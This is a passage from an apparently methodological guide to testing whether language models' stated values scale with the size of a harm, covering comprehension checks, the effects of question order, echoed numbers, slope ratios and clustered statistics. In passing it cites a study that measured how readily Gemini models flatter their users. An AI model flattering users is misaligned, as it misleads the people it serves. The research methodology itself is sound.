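Sund's questionnaires also did the arithmetic for the respondents. The version with squares explained that 3 of the 67 people survive now and that 7 would survive with the program, an increase of 4. By the same calculation, the larger improvement would mean about 10 survivors, an increase of 7. The table also had a column for the increase. Respondents still did not offer more for the larger improvement.

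Trouble with multiplication is therefore a weak explanation for their answers. With the squares, the drop also came mostly from people who had studied at university, who should have had the least trouble with the numbers. But the group with the larger improvement included only about 20 such people, so this finding may be due to chance.

Giving a model the total also tells it what to multiply, which is a harder problem than the multiplication. A tester who writes "720 patient-days of severe pain" just before asking for a price has practically told the model what the price should depend on.

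An unrelated but correct calculation can test whether any large total would have the same effect. For the larger batch, the prompt could add: "The head office has 240 windows on each of 3 floors: 240 × 3 = 720 windows." The version with 8 patients would have 8 windows on each floor, or 24 in all. This keeps the digits and the multiplication but removes their connection to the harm.

The windows are a weak control for the hint because they are obviously irrelevant. A stronger control is a calculation about the pain that doesn't depend on the number of patients, such as "3 days × 24 hours = 72 hours of severe pain for each patient." It is correct in both versions and encourages the model to consider amounts, but doesn't give the total. If adding this line makes the values rise with the number of patients, the model didn't need the total. If the values rise only when the prompt gives the total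 in patient-days, an application failure becomes more likely, though the hint could still explain the rise.

### When formats agree

Suppose a model's values stay flat when quantities are written as bare numerals, and the tester considers misreading and a valuation failure equally likely. If the values are still flat in a second format that would fix misreading four times out of five, the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of a valuation failure, leaving other explanations aside. If the second format would fix misreading only one time in five, the same result moves the odds only to 5 to 4. The strength of the evidence from a second format therefore depends on how much its demands differ from those of bare numerals.

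Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much different ways of asking a model what it prefers agree. He asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five types of prompt, which he calls instruments. Two were versions of the points game, one with numbers and one with words. The other three asked the model to choose between two outcomes, predict that choice, or give the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another. He ran every combination five times.

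Hung then split the variation in the scores into parts. One part, $\sigma^2_{MO}$, is how much the models differ in their ranking of the outcomes in a way that all the instruments share. Another, $\sigma^2_{MIO}$, is how much those differences change with the instrument. The share that depends on the instrument is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MIO}}{\sigma^2_{MIO}+\sigma^2_{MO}} = \frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279} \approx 0.876$$

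The type of prompt changed 87.6% of the apparent differences between models' preferences. In 200 sets of simulated data with no instrument effect, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes that fitted the word scale badly.

The result covers only five of the models because Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 had too much missing data. Claude answered exactly zero to every question about trading rates that Hung could score. The instrument also affected how many responses were usable, with 92.3% usable in the game with words but only 71.9% in the questions about trading rates.

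Most of these instruments ask different questions, so the 87.6% figure can't be attributed to the switch from digits to words. The numeric and verbal versions of the points game ranked the outcomes similarly, with a correlation of 0.86. The choices between pairs of outcomes had a correlation of 0.01 with the numeric game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung warns that an error in his wording for pleasant outcomes in the verbal game could explain the negative figure, but changing the question still mattered far more than changing the notation.

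The 0.86 correlation is also compatible with GPT-4o's results in the earlier pain game. It is between average rankings across all eight models, so it can be high even if some models respond to intensity in only one format. It also doesn't measure how steeply any model's answers rise with the amount at stake.

Hung's figures also show why more runs can't replace more instruments. With $n_I$ instruments and $n_R$ runs of each, the reliability of a model's ranking is

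$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{MO}}{\sigma^2_{MO}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MIO}}{n_I}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_I n_R}}$$

where $\sigma^2_e$, the variation between runs, is 0.3279. A reliability of 1 would mean that a fresh set of instruments and runs would give the same ranking. One run of one instrument gives 0.05, and Hung's full design gives 0.35. With a single instrument, even an unlimited number of runs would give only 0.12. Hung estimates that 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five runs each.

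Other researchers have found more agreement. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The post announcing it, *new experimental paper on llm welfare*, reports that the two agreed to a notable degree, more in some models than in others. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that several independent measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more as models get larger. But size alone doesn't guarantee agreement, since the five models in Hung's main analysis included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

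In a scope test, agreement between formats is most useful when the formats need different skills, such as a bare numeral, a ratio and a list with its length held constant. If the values stay flat in all of them, a problem with one notation is unlikely to be the cause. But a stock answer, a ceiling on the answer scale or a habit of saying yes could still keep the values flat, because none of these depends on how the prompt shows the quantity. To detect them, the tester has to change the question or the way the model answers it.

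## Ordering the questions and separating the conversations

A comprehension check can change the answer it is meant to help interpret, because a language model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own replies. Suppose the tester asks how many patient-days of severe pain the contaminated medicine will cause, and the model correctly says 720. In the same conversation, the tester then asks how much the health service should spend. The model now has a total to work from and a hint that totals matter. In the version with 8 patients, its total is 24. If it multiplies both totals by the same price per patient-day, the amounts it recommends will rise in exact proportion to the harm, whereas without the check it might have said $500 both times.

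This is the same problem as putting a worked calculation in the prompt, except that the model writes the calculation itself. So the tester has to decide which questions may share a conversation.

### Ten models rating wins and losses

The best evidence on how earlier answers affect later ones comes from Marks and Vollberg, who ran their rating task in three ways. They told the model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random, and that the right pick would win (or lose) a stated sum. The model rated how that outcome would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They used 20 sums from £0.20 to £12, each as both a gain and a loss.

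In the first condition, each outcome had its own prompt. In the second, each prompt began with the earlier questions and the model's answers to them. In the third, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model returned a list of ratings. Nine chat models completed the first condition, and two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also completed the other two. The tenth model was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. Each model completed 30 independent runs per condition, except the base model, whose 60 runs came from an earlier round.

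Marks and Vollberg summarized the ratings with a power law, fitted separately to gains and losses:

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

Here $x$ is the sum of money and $\beta$ is the size of the rating for £1. Taking logarithms gives $\ln v = \ln\beta + \rho\ln x$, so the exponent $\rho$ is the scope elasticity of the ratings.

When the nine chat models rated each outcome alone, their exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest. An exponent of 0.01 means that the rating rises by about 4% over that range, and an exponent of 0.37 means that it rises about four and a half times. The last two columns of this table follow from the fitted curves for gains:

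| Model | What the model saw | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating for winning £0.20 | Rating for winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One outcome | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers too | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All outcomes together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | One outcome | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier answers too | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 48 |
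| GPT-5 nano | All outcomes together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 18 |

The share-trading version showed the same pattern. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when each outcome was presented alone, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier answers were visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 when all outcomes were presented together.

Joint presentation also changed the answer format, and having to list 40 whole numbers might lead a model to spread out its ratings whatever it is rating. The condition with earlier answers visible is better evidence because the model still gave one rating at a time. Its prompts were longer, but Marks and Vollberg see no obvious reason why length alone would make ratings more proportional.

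The joint prompt also told the models to treat every trial as an independent scenario, but their ratings were still almost proportional. Testers should not expect a model to ignore a check left in the conversation just because they tell it to.

Earlier answers can also distort later ones if the model can see them. When Kimi K2.5 chose between a gamble and a sure sum in a fresh prompt, it took 94% of the gambles that paid more on average than the sure sum and 10% of those that paid less. With its earlier ratings and choices in view, it took 74% and 26%. For the share-trading version, Marks and Vollberg kept earlier choices out of the history so that the model could not fall into a habit. For the same reason, a comprehension check at the end of a long conversation could understate what a model understands.

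These results concern ratings, and answers given in money may depend less on context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that people who name a price compare the option with market prices they already know, so the other information on the page influences them less. The prediction covers features that closely track market prices, such as the floor area of an apartment. Severe pain has no market price, so the prediction may not apply to it. Context did affect the budget figures in the early GPT-3.5 test, which scaled only when all the questions shared one chat.

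### Choices as a built-in comparison

The experiment had no comprehension check, but the gambles can partly stand in for one because they used the same sums. These are the results for the nine chat models, with every question in its own prompt:

| Model | Rating exponent, gains | Rating exponent, losses | Better gambles taken | Worse gambles taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
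| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

A "better" gamble is one with a higher average payout than the sure option. Five models took at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones, although their ratings rose very slowly with the sums. Many of the choices required more than spotting the larger number. In a third of the trials, for instance, the model had to choose between a 50% chance of a prize and a smaller sure win, so a model that always picked the larger number would have taken the bad gambles too. These five models could evidently read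 the sums and calculate with them, which makes misreading a poor explanation for their flat ratings.

That isn't true of GPT-4o mini, which had the flattest ratings and took more than half of the bad gambles. Llama 4 Maverick's choices hardly followed the payouts either, but its ratings for losses had the highest exponent in the table.

The comparison is imperfect even for the top five. The choices have no strictly right answers, because a model may turn down a better gamble out of caution. Marks and Vollberg also point out that a choice always involves two outcomes, while an isolated rating involves only one. They therefore decline to conclude that the models' feelings and decisions draw on separate values. A closer comparison would have used a question that showed only one sum and had a right answer, such as the average payout of a 50% chance of £12.

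### Answers that echo the prompt

Some answers rise with the quantity because the model has copied it. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had to supply the next few words of an unfinished sentence about the rating it would give for winning a certain sum. In 191 of its 4,626 usable answers, about 4%, the rating was the sum in the prompt. Copying the sum produces an elasticity of exactly 1, so it looks like perfect sensitivity to scope.

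The echoes hardly affected this experiment. The base model's exponent was still only about 0.07, and dropping every suspect answer raised its average rating for winning £5 from 41 to 43. The largest sum was £12 on a scale that ended at 50, so a copied number could not change the average much.

With large quantities and no upper limit on the answer, a few echoes can create most of a scope effect. Suppose a model says $500 in 96% of runs, whatever the harm, and copies the number of victims in the other 4%. Its average payment is $488 for 200 victims and $8,480 for 200,000:

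$$E = \frac{\ln(8{,}480/488)}{\ln(1{,}000)} \approx 0.41$$

The median is $500 both times. Careless answers that fall back on a fixed figure flatten the average, while these make it steeper.

Software can also produce echoes. Marks and Vollberg's program took the last number in each reply as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so in 25 of 2,400 cases the program recorded a later number, such as a sum of money. They found these errors by checking the stored replies, which is a good reason to keep the full text of every answer.

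GPT-5 nano's results are harder to classify when it rated all outcomes together. In 25 of the 30 runs, it rated every outcome at face value, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings because they have the right sign and treat gains and losses alike. That is reasonable as a description of the model's answers, but the ratings are weak evidence of a value, because copying the number and adding a sign would produce the same list.

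Their filter flagged only ratings identical to the sum without its sign, so in each of these runs it caught the 11 whole-pound gains but missed the losses and the rounded sums. A better filter would also compare rounded numbers and ignore the sign. The tester can also change the unit, because a model that copies will answer 12 to "£12" and 1,200 to "1,200 pence", although the two are worth the same.

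### People asked once and people asked twice

Economists and psychologists had the same argument about surveys. In a between-person test, each group sees one quantity, as in the bird study, while in a within-person test the same people answer questions about several. In *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that people in a between-person test picture a typical case, such as one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and respond to how that image makes them feel. The number adds little unless something draws attention to it. They cite a British survey in which people would pay 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries, an elasticity of 0.23.

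By their account, asking about several quantities tells people that quantity matters and gives them a standard for judging whether a number is large. A comprehension check placed before the valuation does both. They add that responding to scope under some conditions doesn't show that people always use it properly.

Carson disputed the assertion that few between-person tests existed, counting more than 30. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade refer readers to earlier work by Carson and Mitchell and to Frederick and Fischhoff's *Scope (in)sensitivity in elicited valuations* (1998) for details of the controversy.

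Asking the same person about both sizes doesn't always make their answers more sensitive to scope. In *Scale sensitivity and question order in the contingent valuation method*, Andersson and Svensson (2014) went back to their survey of Swedish students that had linked scope sensitivity to test scores. Each student had valued two cuts in the risk of dying in a bus accident, 4 in 100,000 and 6 in 100,000, with the order varied between students. A proportional answer would be 1.5 times as high for the larger cut.

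| Comparison | Ratio of payments | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, smaller cut first | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Same students, larger cut first | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| Different students, first answers only | 1.61 | 1.17 |

The response was strongest in the between-person comparison. Using the first answers and adjusting for the students' characteristics, Andersson and Svensson estimated an elasticity of about 0.97 and could not reject proportionality. They suspect that students anchored their second answer to their first, which would keep the two close together. But the first answers weren't fully isolated, because every student knew in advance that there would be two risk reductions.

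The effect of order is also hard to predict. The difference between the two within-person ratios was significant only at the 10% level, and an earlier study by Nielsen and Kjaer found more sensitivity when the larger reduction came first. Clark and Friesen found order effects even when people made real purchases of private goods, but order did not change how sensitive their answers were to scope.

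Fundraisers have deliberately tried to make donors sensitive to scope. In *Unit Asking* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues asked donors for a hypothetical amount to help one needy person before asking what they would give to a whole group. Donations to the group rose a great deal. Hsee's team attributed the increase to consistency, since donors who would otherwise have ignored the group's size now had a per-person amount to scale up.

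Data Colada found the effect in both of its replications, but it was smaller, at 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations compared with 0.88 in the original, and the 0.24 result was only marginally significant. Unlike the original donors, the replication participants already gave less for one child than for 20, so the first question may have anchored some of them to a low figure. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* extended the method to a series of questions and is subtitled "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity".

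An earlier question can make people's later answers more proportional or keep them close to the first figure. A tester therefore can't assume that a check always makes a model look more sensitive, and has to measure the effect for each model and prompt.

### Two readings of joint presentation

The near-proportional ratings may mean that comparing amounts helps respondents express a value that isolated questions fail to capture. A respondent who sees only £2 may not know whether that is a lot in this setting. The flat ratings would then reflect the lack of a reference point, and the joint ratings would be the better measure.

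Isolated ratings can mislead, but a famous experiment by Michael Birnbaum is weaker evidence of this than it seems. One group rated how large the number 9 is, another rated 221, and 9 got the higher rating. The usual explanation is that each number calls up its own comparison set, so 9 seems large among single digits. But *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) traced the result to the original scale of 1 to 10 and the task's instructions.

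The other reading is that seeing the sums in a list leads a model to rate them consistently, without the ratings reflecting any underlying value. A model that sees £6 and £12 together can give the second twice the rating of the first because that is the obvious pattern. The details of the joint ratings favor this reading. Kimi K2.5's fitted curve reaches 50, the top of the scale, exactly at the largest sum on the list, as if the model had divided the scale by £12. GPT-5 nano mostly copied the sums as its ratings. The two models reached nearly the same exponent by different rules, and both rules would work equally well on a list of meaningless numbers.

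The rating levels are also a problem for the first reading. GPT-5 nano's fitted rating for winning £1 was about 27 when it saw that outcome alone and about 2 when it saw the whole list. If the list revealed a value that already existed, the isolated rating was more than ten times too high. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct valuations when asked instead of retrieving stored ones. On that view, neither presentation reveals a true value, although one may predict a model's behavior better than the other.

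They also tested whether ratings help predict choices when the model can see its own ratings. For Kimi K2.5, the ratings predicted choices better than a formula based on money alone and shared across all 30 runs, though the advantage was not statistically significant in the share-trading version. The ratings did worse than money formulas fitted to each run. For GPT-5 nano, they did worse than even the shared formula. These results are not robust evidence that the ratings guide decisions.

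Isolated questions aren't neutral either, because seeing a single treatment is itself a context, as Greenwald (1976) notes in *Within-Subjects Designs*. For a model, that context is often the way people usually write about such an event, which gives the model no reason to dwell on the event's size.

In a joint prompt, the payments may express a value, or the model may be spreading its answers over a fixed range. The tester can help to separate these readings by extending the list, so that the number of patients runs from 8 to 24,000 instead of from 8 to 240. The payment for 240 patients should stay about the same if the payments express a value, but it will fall if the model is spreading its answers over a fixed range.

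Next, the tester can hold the harm constant and vary something irrelevant, such as the number of windows in the company's head office. If payments rise with the number of windows, the list itself is causing the increase.

The third change varies severity as well as number. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report that people who see several quantities tend to add a bit for a larger number instead of multiplying. For each of several threatened species, people in one experiment said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to restoring that species. The appeal of the species and the size of its decline each added a nearly fixed amount, regardless of the other. Suppose a model would pay $100 to spare 8 patients mild pain, $400 to spare 8 patients severe pain and $3,000 to spare 240 patients mild pain. If it gives each patient equal weight, it should pay $12,000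 to spare 240 patients severe pain. If it instead adds $2,900 for the larger number, it will pay $3,300.

### A practical layout

The main scope result should come from conversations that contain one valuation and nothing else. For the contaminated medicine, the layout could look like this:

| Group | What each conversation contains | Conversations per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation alone | The story and the payment question | 100 |
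| Check alone | The same story and a question with a right answer | 100 |
| Check first | The story, the check, the model's answer, then the payment question | 30 |
| Irrelevant sum first | The story, a sum about windows, the model's answer, then the payment question | 30 |

The first two groups use separate conversations, so neither question can affect the other. Comparing the check-first group with the valuation-only group shows how much the check changes the valuation. If payments rise faster in the check-first group, the group given an irrelevant sum shows whether any arithmetic question would have the same effect. The tester should report the groups separately, because pooling them would mix the model's usual answers with answers prompted by the check.

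Thirty conversations are enough to detect a large change. With two quantities, the standard error of the elasticity is approximately

$$SE(E) = \frac{s}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers at each quantity, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of conversations. If $s$ is 0.5 and the quantities are 8 and 240, the standard error is 0.02 in the valuation-only group and 0.04 in the check-first group. The margin of error on the difference between them is then about 0.08. Earlier answers raised the exponents in Marks and Vollberg's experiment by 0.18 to 0.36, which this design would easily detect. A model with more variable answers needs more conversations.

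The tester can also add a check after the valuation in the same conversation, provided the model doesn't see it until it has stated its payment. The check then can't affect that payment, and each check can be matched to a particular valuation, which isn't possible when the two run in parallel conversations. The stated payment may affect the model's answer to the check, though, so this works best as a supplement to the separate checks.

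Some chat products carry information from one conversation to the next. To keep conversations separate, the tester should turn this feature off or use the API. Marks and Vollberg sent every prompt as an independent call and used no memory features.

When several quantities share a prompt, each run should list them in a new random order. The tester can then compare the results of runs that began with a small quantity with those that began with a large one. When the questions come one at a time, the tester should also analyze the first answer in each conversation separately, since no earlier answer could have influenced it.

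Researchers should also send the calls in random order, with all the groups mixed together. Marks and Vollberg reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that may route requests for the same model name to different versions of the software over time. If all the valuations ran on Monday and all the checks on Thursday, a version change in between could look like a difference between the tasks. Cost is rarely a reason to combine the questions, since model access for both of their studies cost about $70.

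## Calculating how much number errors explain

Misread numbers may explain all, part or none of a flat result. The tester can estimate how much they explain by comparing how steeply the model's answers rise in different tasks that use the same quantities.

### Three slopes and a ratio

In the contaminated medicine story, the number of patients can range from 200 to 200,000, with each question in its own conversation. The valuation item asks for the most the health service should spend to prevent the harm. A size question asks how many patient-days of severe pain the batch will cause. The matched control task asks what it will cost to refund a $30 fee to every patient harmed, so its answers are in dollars, like the valuations.

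The tester fits a straight line to the logarithms of each set of answers:

$$\ln V = a_V + b_V \ln Q \qquad \ln S = a_S + b_S \ln Q \qquad \ln C = a_C + b_C \ln Q$$

Here $Q$ is the number of patients, $V$ the payment, $S$ the size estimate and $C$ the control answer. Each slope is a scope elasticity. A model that gets every total right has a slope of 1 for both the size question and the control.

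Now suppose the payment depends on the harm only through how large the model takes the harm to be. If a 1% rise in perceived size raises the payment by $g$ percent, then

$$V = kS^{g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_V = g \times b_S \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{b_V}{b_S}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The ratio $g$ is the remaining value slope, which shows how the payment responds to the harm as the model perceives it.

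These two invented models have equally flat payments:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation slope | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Size slope | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Remaining value slope | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 |
| Rise in payment for 1,000 times as many patients | 4 times | 4 times |
| Rise in size estimate for 1,000 times as many patients | 501 times | 5.6 times |

Number errors explain little of Model C's result, because its size estimates rise about 500-fold while its payments rise only fourfold. Number errors explain most of Model D's result, because its payments also rise fourfold but its size estimates rise only 5.6-fold.

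If the prediction was a proportional rise, the tester can also calculate what percentage of the shortfall is due to number errors. Slopes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the share is $\ln b_S / \ln b_V$. This is 7% for Model C and 86% for Model D.

The control's slope could also serve as the denominator. Suppose Model C's control slope were only 0.30. The model would then identify the size of the harm but fail to reflect it fully in the sums of money it gave. Dividing by 0.30 instead would raise the remaining value slope from 0.22 to 0.67. The tester should report both ratios when they differ this much.

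### What the ratio assumes

The main assumption is that the model uses the same perceived size when it values the harm as when it answers the size question. The size question practically prompts the model to multiply, but the valuation item doesn't. If the model doesn't multiply in the valuation, its size slope overstates the perceived size it used there, and the ratio comes out too low. A low ratio is therefore evidence against misreading, but it can't separate an application failure from a valuation failure.

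The size question must also ask for the number the model itself believes. In the article that the EPA reprinted, Hammitt points out that survey respondents may combine the stated risk with their own view of how well a program would work, and value the result. Researchers can't work out what these respondents would pay per unit of risk without learning which risk they had in mind. Similarly, a model that doubts the 200,000 could still report 600,000 patient-days if the question sounds like an arithmetic exercise. It is therefore better to ask "How many patient-days of pain do you expect?" than "How many does the text imply?"

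Stated estimates can err in the other direction. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that models represented magnitudes accurately even when their answers were wrong. If the valuation uses the accurate internal figure, errors in the stated estimate make the size slope too low and the ratio too high.

The formula is also valid only if quantity affects the payment by no other route. If a model copies digits from the prompt into its payment, quantity has a second route, and the ratio can exceed 1.

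Finally, the lines have to be roughly straight. If payments rise tenfold between 200 and 2,000 patients and then stop rising, the overall slope up to 200,000 is about 0.33, which describes neither part. The tester should plot the points and calculate the slope between each pair of neighboring quantities before relying on the overall slope.

### Noise, limits and guesses

Both lines are fitted against the true number of patients, $Q$, because $Q$ has no error. Economists call the ratio of their slopes an instrumental variable estimate. Plotting payments directly against size estimates would give too shallow a slope, because the size estimates contain random error. If random error accounts for half the variation in $\ln S$, and the two tasks run in separate conversations, that slope comes out at half its true value.

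Noise still makes the ratio less certain, especially when the size slope is small. When the two slopes come from separate conversations, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

$$SE(g) \approx g\sqrt{\left(\frac{SE(b_V)}{b_V}\right)^2+\left(\frac{SE(b_S)}{b_S}\right)^2}$$

If every slope has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.16 to 0.29 for Model C and 0.50 to 1.10 for Model D. When the size slope is indistinguishable from zero, the ratio is meaningless and the tester should report only the slopes.

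A limited answer scale biases the ratio if it affects only one task. Suppose Model D had rated the harm from 0 to 100, and the cap at 100 had reduced its valuation slope to 0.10. If its size estimates had no limit, the ratio would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, and number errors would seem to matter less than they do. Limiting only the size estimates would raise the ratio. Both questions should accept any number if possible.

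Fallback answers work in a similar way. If a model gives a fixed figure in a share $q_V$ of its valuations and $q_S$ of its size estimates, each slope shrinks by that share:

$$g_{\text{observed}} = g \times \frac{1-q_V}{1-q_S}$$

If a model guesses in equal shares of its size estimates and valuations, the effects on its ratio cancel out. But if Model C guesses in 30% of its size estimates and never in its valuations, its ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.32.

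Taking logarithms does reduce the distortion from copied numbers. In the earlier example, where a model copies the number of victims in 4% of runs, the elasticity calculated from average payments is 0.41. A line fitted to the logarithms of the individual answers has a slope of only 0.04.

### Why dropping failed items can mislead

A tester might prefer to drop every story in which the model fails the comprehension check and analyze the rest. The dispute over Oprea's mirrors showed how much a result can depend on such a filter. With a language model, the filter has a further fault, because the stories that survive tend to be the easy ones. Here is an invented test with 40 stories:

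| Stories | Size slope | Valuation slope | Remaining value slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that need one step of arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 that need several steps | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| All 40 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The filter removes the harder half of the stories. In the rest, the tester finds a valuation slope of 0.20 with perfect comprehension and concludes that number errors explain nothing. This conclusion is correct for the one-step stories but badly wrong for the others. The figure for all 40 stories describes neither group well, so the tester should keep every story and report the groups separately.

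Dropping individual quantities can also make the slope estimate less precise. If a model fails mostly on the larger numbers, a filter may leave only two quantities, 200 and 2,000 patients. The range then shrinks from a thousandfold to tenfold, and the standard error of the slope triples if the number of answers at each end stays the same.

Andersson and Svensson raise the same worry about human respondents, that excluding those who fail a probability test could leave values that don't represent the population the survey is about.

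### Runs are not independent subjects

A hundred runs of one prompt share the same story, wording and numbers, even though they look like a hundred respondents in a spreadsheet. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on misbehavior in language models, explains why the mistake of counting them separately is hard to spot. It shrinks the margin of error without changing the estimate, so the result looks more certain than it is.

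The error can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined how readily Google's Gemini models flatter their users, and first treated 8,830 responses as independent although they came from only 350 prompts. The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With $\rho$ at 0.171, the design effect was 5.15. The 8,830 responses held about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The direction of every main effect survived the correction.

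Kish's formula applies to averages. For a scope test, what matters more is how much the slope differs from story to story. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true slopes across stories, $w$ the standard error of one story's slope due to random variation between runs, and $J$ the number of stories. The standard error of the average slope is

$$SE(\bar b) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + w^2}{J}}$$

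Suppose 100 runs per quantity give each story a $w$ of 0.02, as in the earlier layout, and the slopes vary between stories with a $\tau$ of 0.15. With 20 stories, the standard error is 0.034. Unlimited runs would barely reduce it, but using 80 stories would halve it. A tester with only one story can calculate a small standard error, but it applies only to that story.

Marks and Vollberg resampled whole simulated participants, each a separate series of calls to the same model, and state that the resulting intervals describe one model under one set of prompts. Their 95% interval for the difference between Kimi K2.5's exponents for gains and losses ran only from 0.018 to 0.038. But when the story and unit changed between the gambling task and the share-trading task, the isolated exponents for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.26–0.43, a much larger effect than such narrow intervals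 would suggest.

### Resampling by story

The bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times from random selections of the data, can take variation between stories into account if it draws whole stories. These invented slopes come from six:

| Story | Valuation slope | Size slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
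| 6 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The program draws six stories at random, with repeats allowed. Each time it picks a story, it takes all of that story's valuations, size estimates and control answers. It then averages the slopes and divides to get a ratio. A draw of stories 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6 gives a ratio of 0.25, and a draw of 1, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 6 gives 0.17. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval, which for these stories runs from about 0.15 to just over 0.30.

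The program should divide one average slope by the other instead of averaging six separate ratios, because one story with a size slope near zero would produce a very large ratio and dominate the average. If there are few runs, the program can also redraw them within each chosen story.

Six stories are too few for a trustworthy interval. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, or groups of related answers, for one common method of correcting standard errors. It warns that studies comparing 11 to 20 models, each treated as a cluster, will have a false alarm rate of 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends choosing the unit of analysis before collecting data, reporting the number of clusters and how strongly answers within them correlate, and using corrected methods when there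 are few clusters.

### What happened when surveys measured comprehension

Research on people gives conflicting answers about how far poor number skills explain flat values. In the late 1990s, Hammitt and John Graham ran two national telephone surveys with about 1,000 respondents each. *Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude?* (Hammitt and Graham, 1997) reported that people offered no more to avoid contaminated food when the reduction in risk was ten times as large. The researchers tried to make the risks easier to picture, for instance by comparing 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, but this had a modest effect.

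Andersson and Svensson (1999) found that keeping only the respondents who had answered one probability question correctly did not change the scope result, but that respondents who felt more confident about their answers came closer to the theoretical prediction.

The filter's failure is weak evidence against number errors as an explanation, because the remaining respondents could have answered one question correctly without having a size slope close to 1.

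Hammitt and Graham's next study, with Phaedra Corso, points the other way. It asked separate groups what they would pay to cut their yearly risk of dying in a car accident by 5 or by 10 in 100,000. Some saw a visual aid, such as a risk ladder, which places risks on a scale. The article reprinted by the EPA gives these results:

| Visual aid | Ratio of median payments for twice the reduction | Elasticity |
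|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear risk ladder | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic risk ladder | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| 25,000 dots | 1.93 | 0.95 |

If the dots gave people an accurate sense of the risk and changed nothing else, the remaining value slope is 0.95, and the size slope without an aid must have been about 0.14 / 0.95 = 0.15. Number errors would then explain nearly all of the flatness. But the difference between the dots and no aid is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level, and Sund's array of squares didn't produce a similar improvement in Sweden.

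### Andersson and Svensson's 200 students

Andersson and Svensson measured number skills in more detail. They gave 200 students at Karlstad University five minutes for 17 questions on probability, logic and calculation. One was the well-known puzzle that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost 110 kronor together and the bat costs 100 kronor more than the ball. Nine students in ten got it wrong, and nearly all of those answered 10 kronor instead of 5.

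The students then valued the two cuts in bus-accident risk, the larger 1.5 times the smaller. Among those who scored 11 or more on the test, 77% offered more for the larger cut, compared with 59% of those who scored 10 or less. The ratio of the two offers also differed from 1.5 by less on average among the high scorers (0.38 compared with 0.57), though that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

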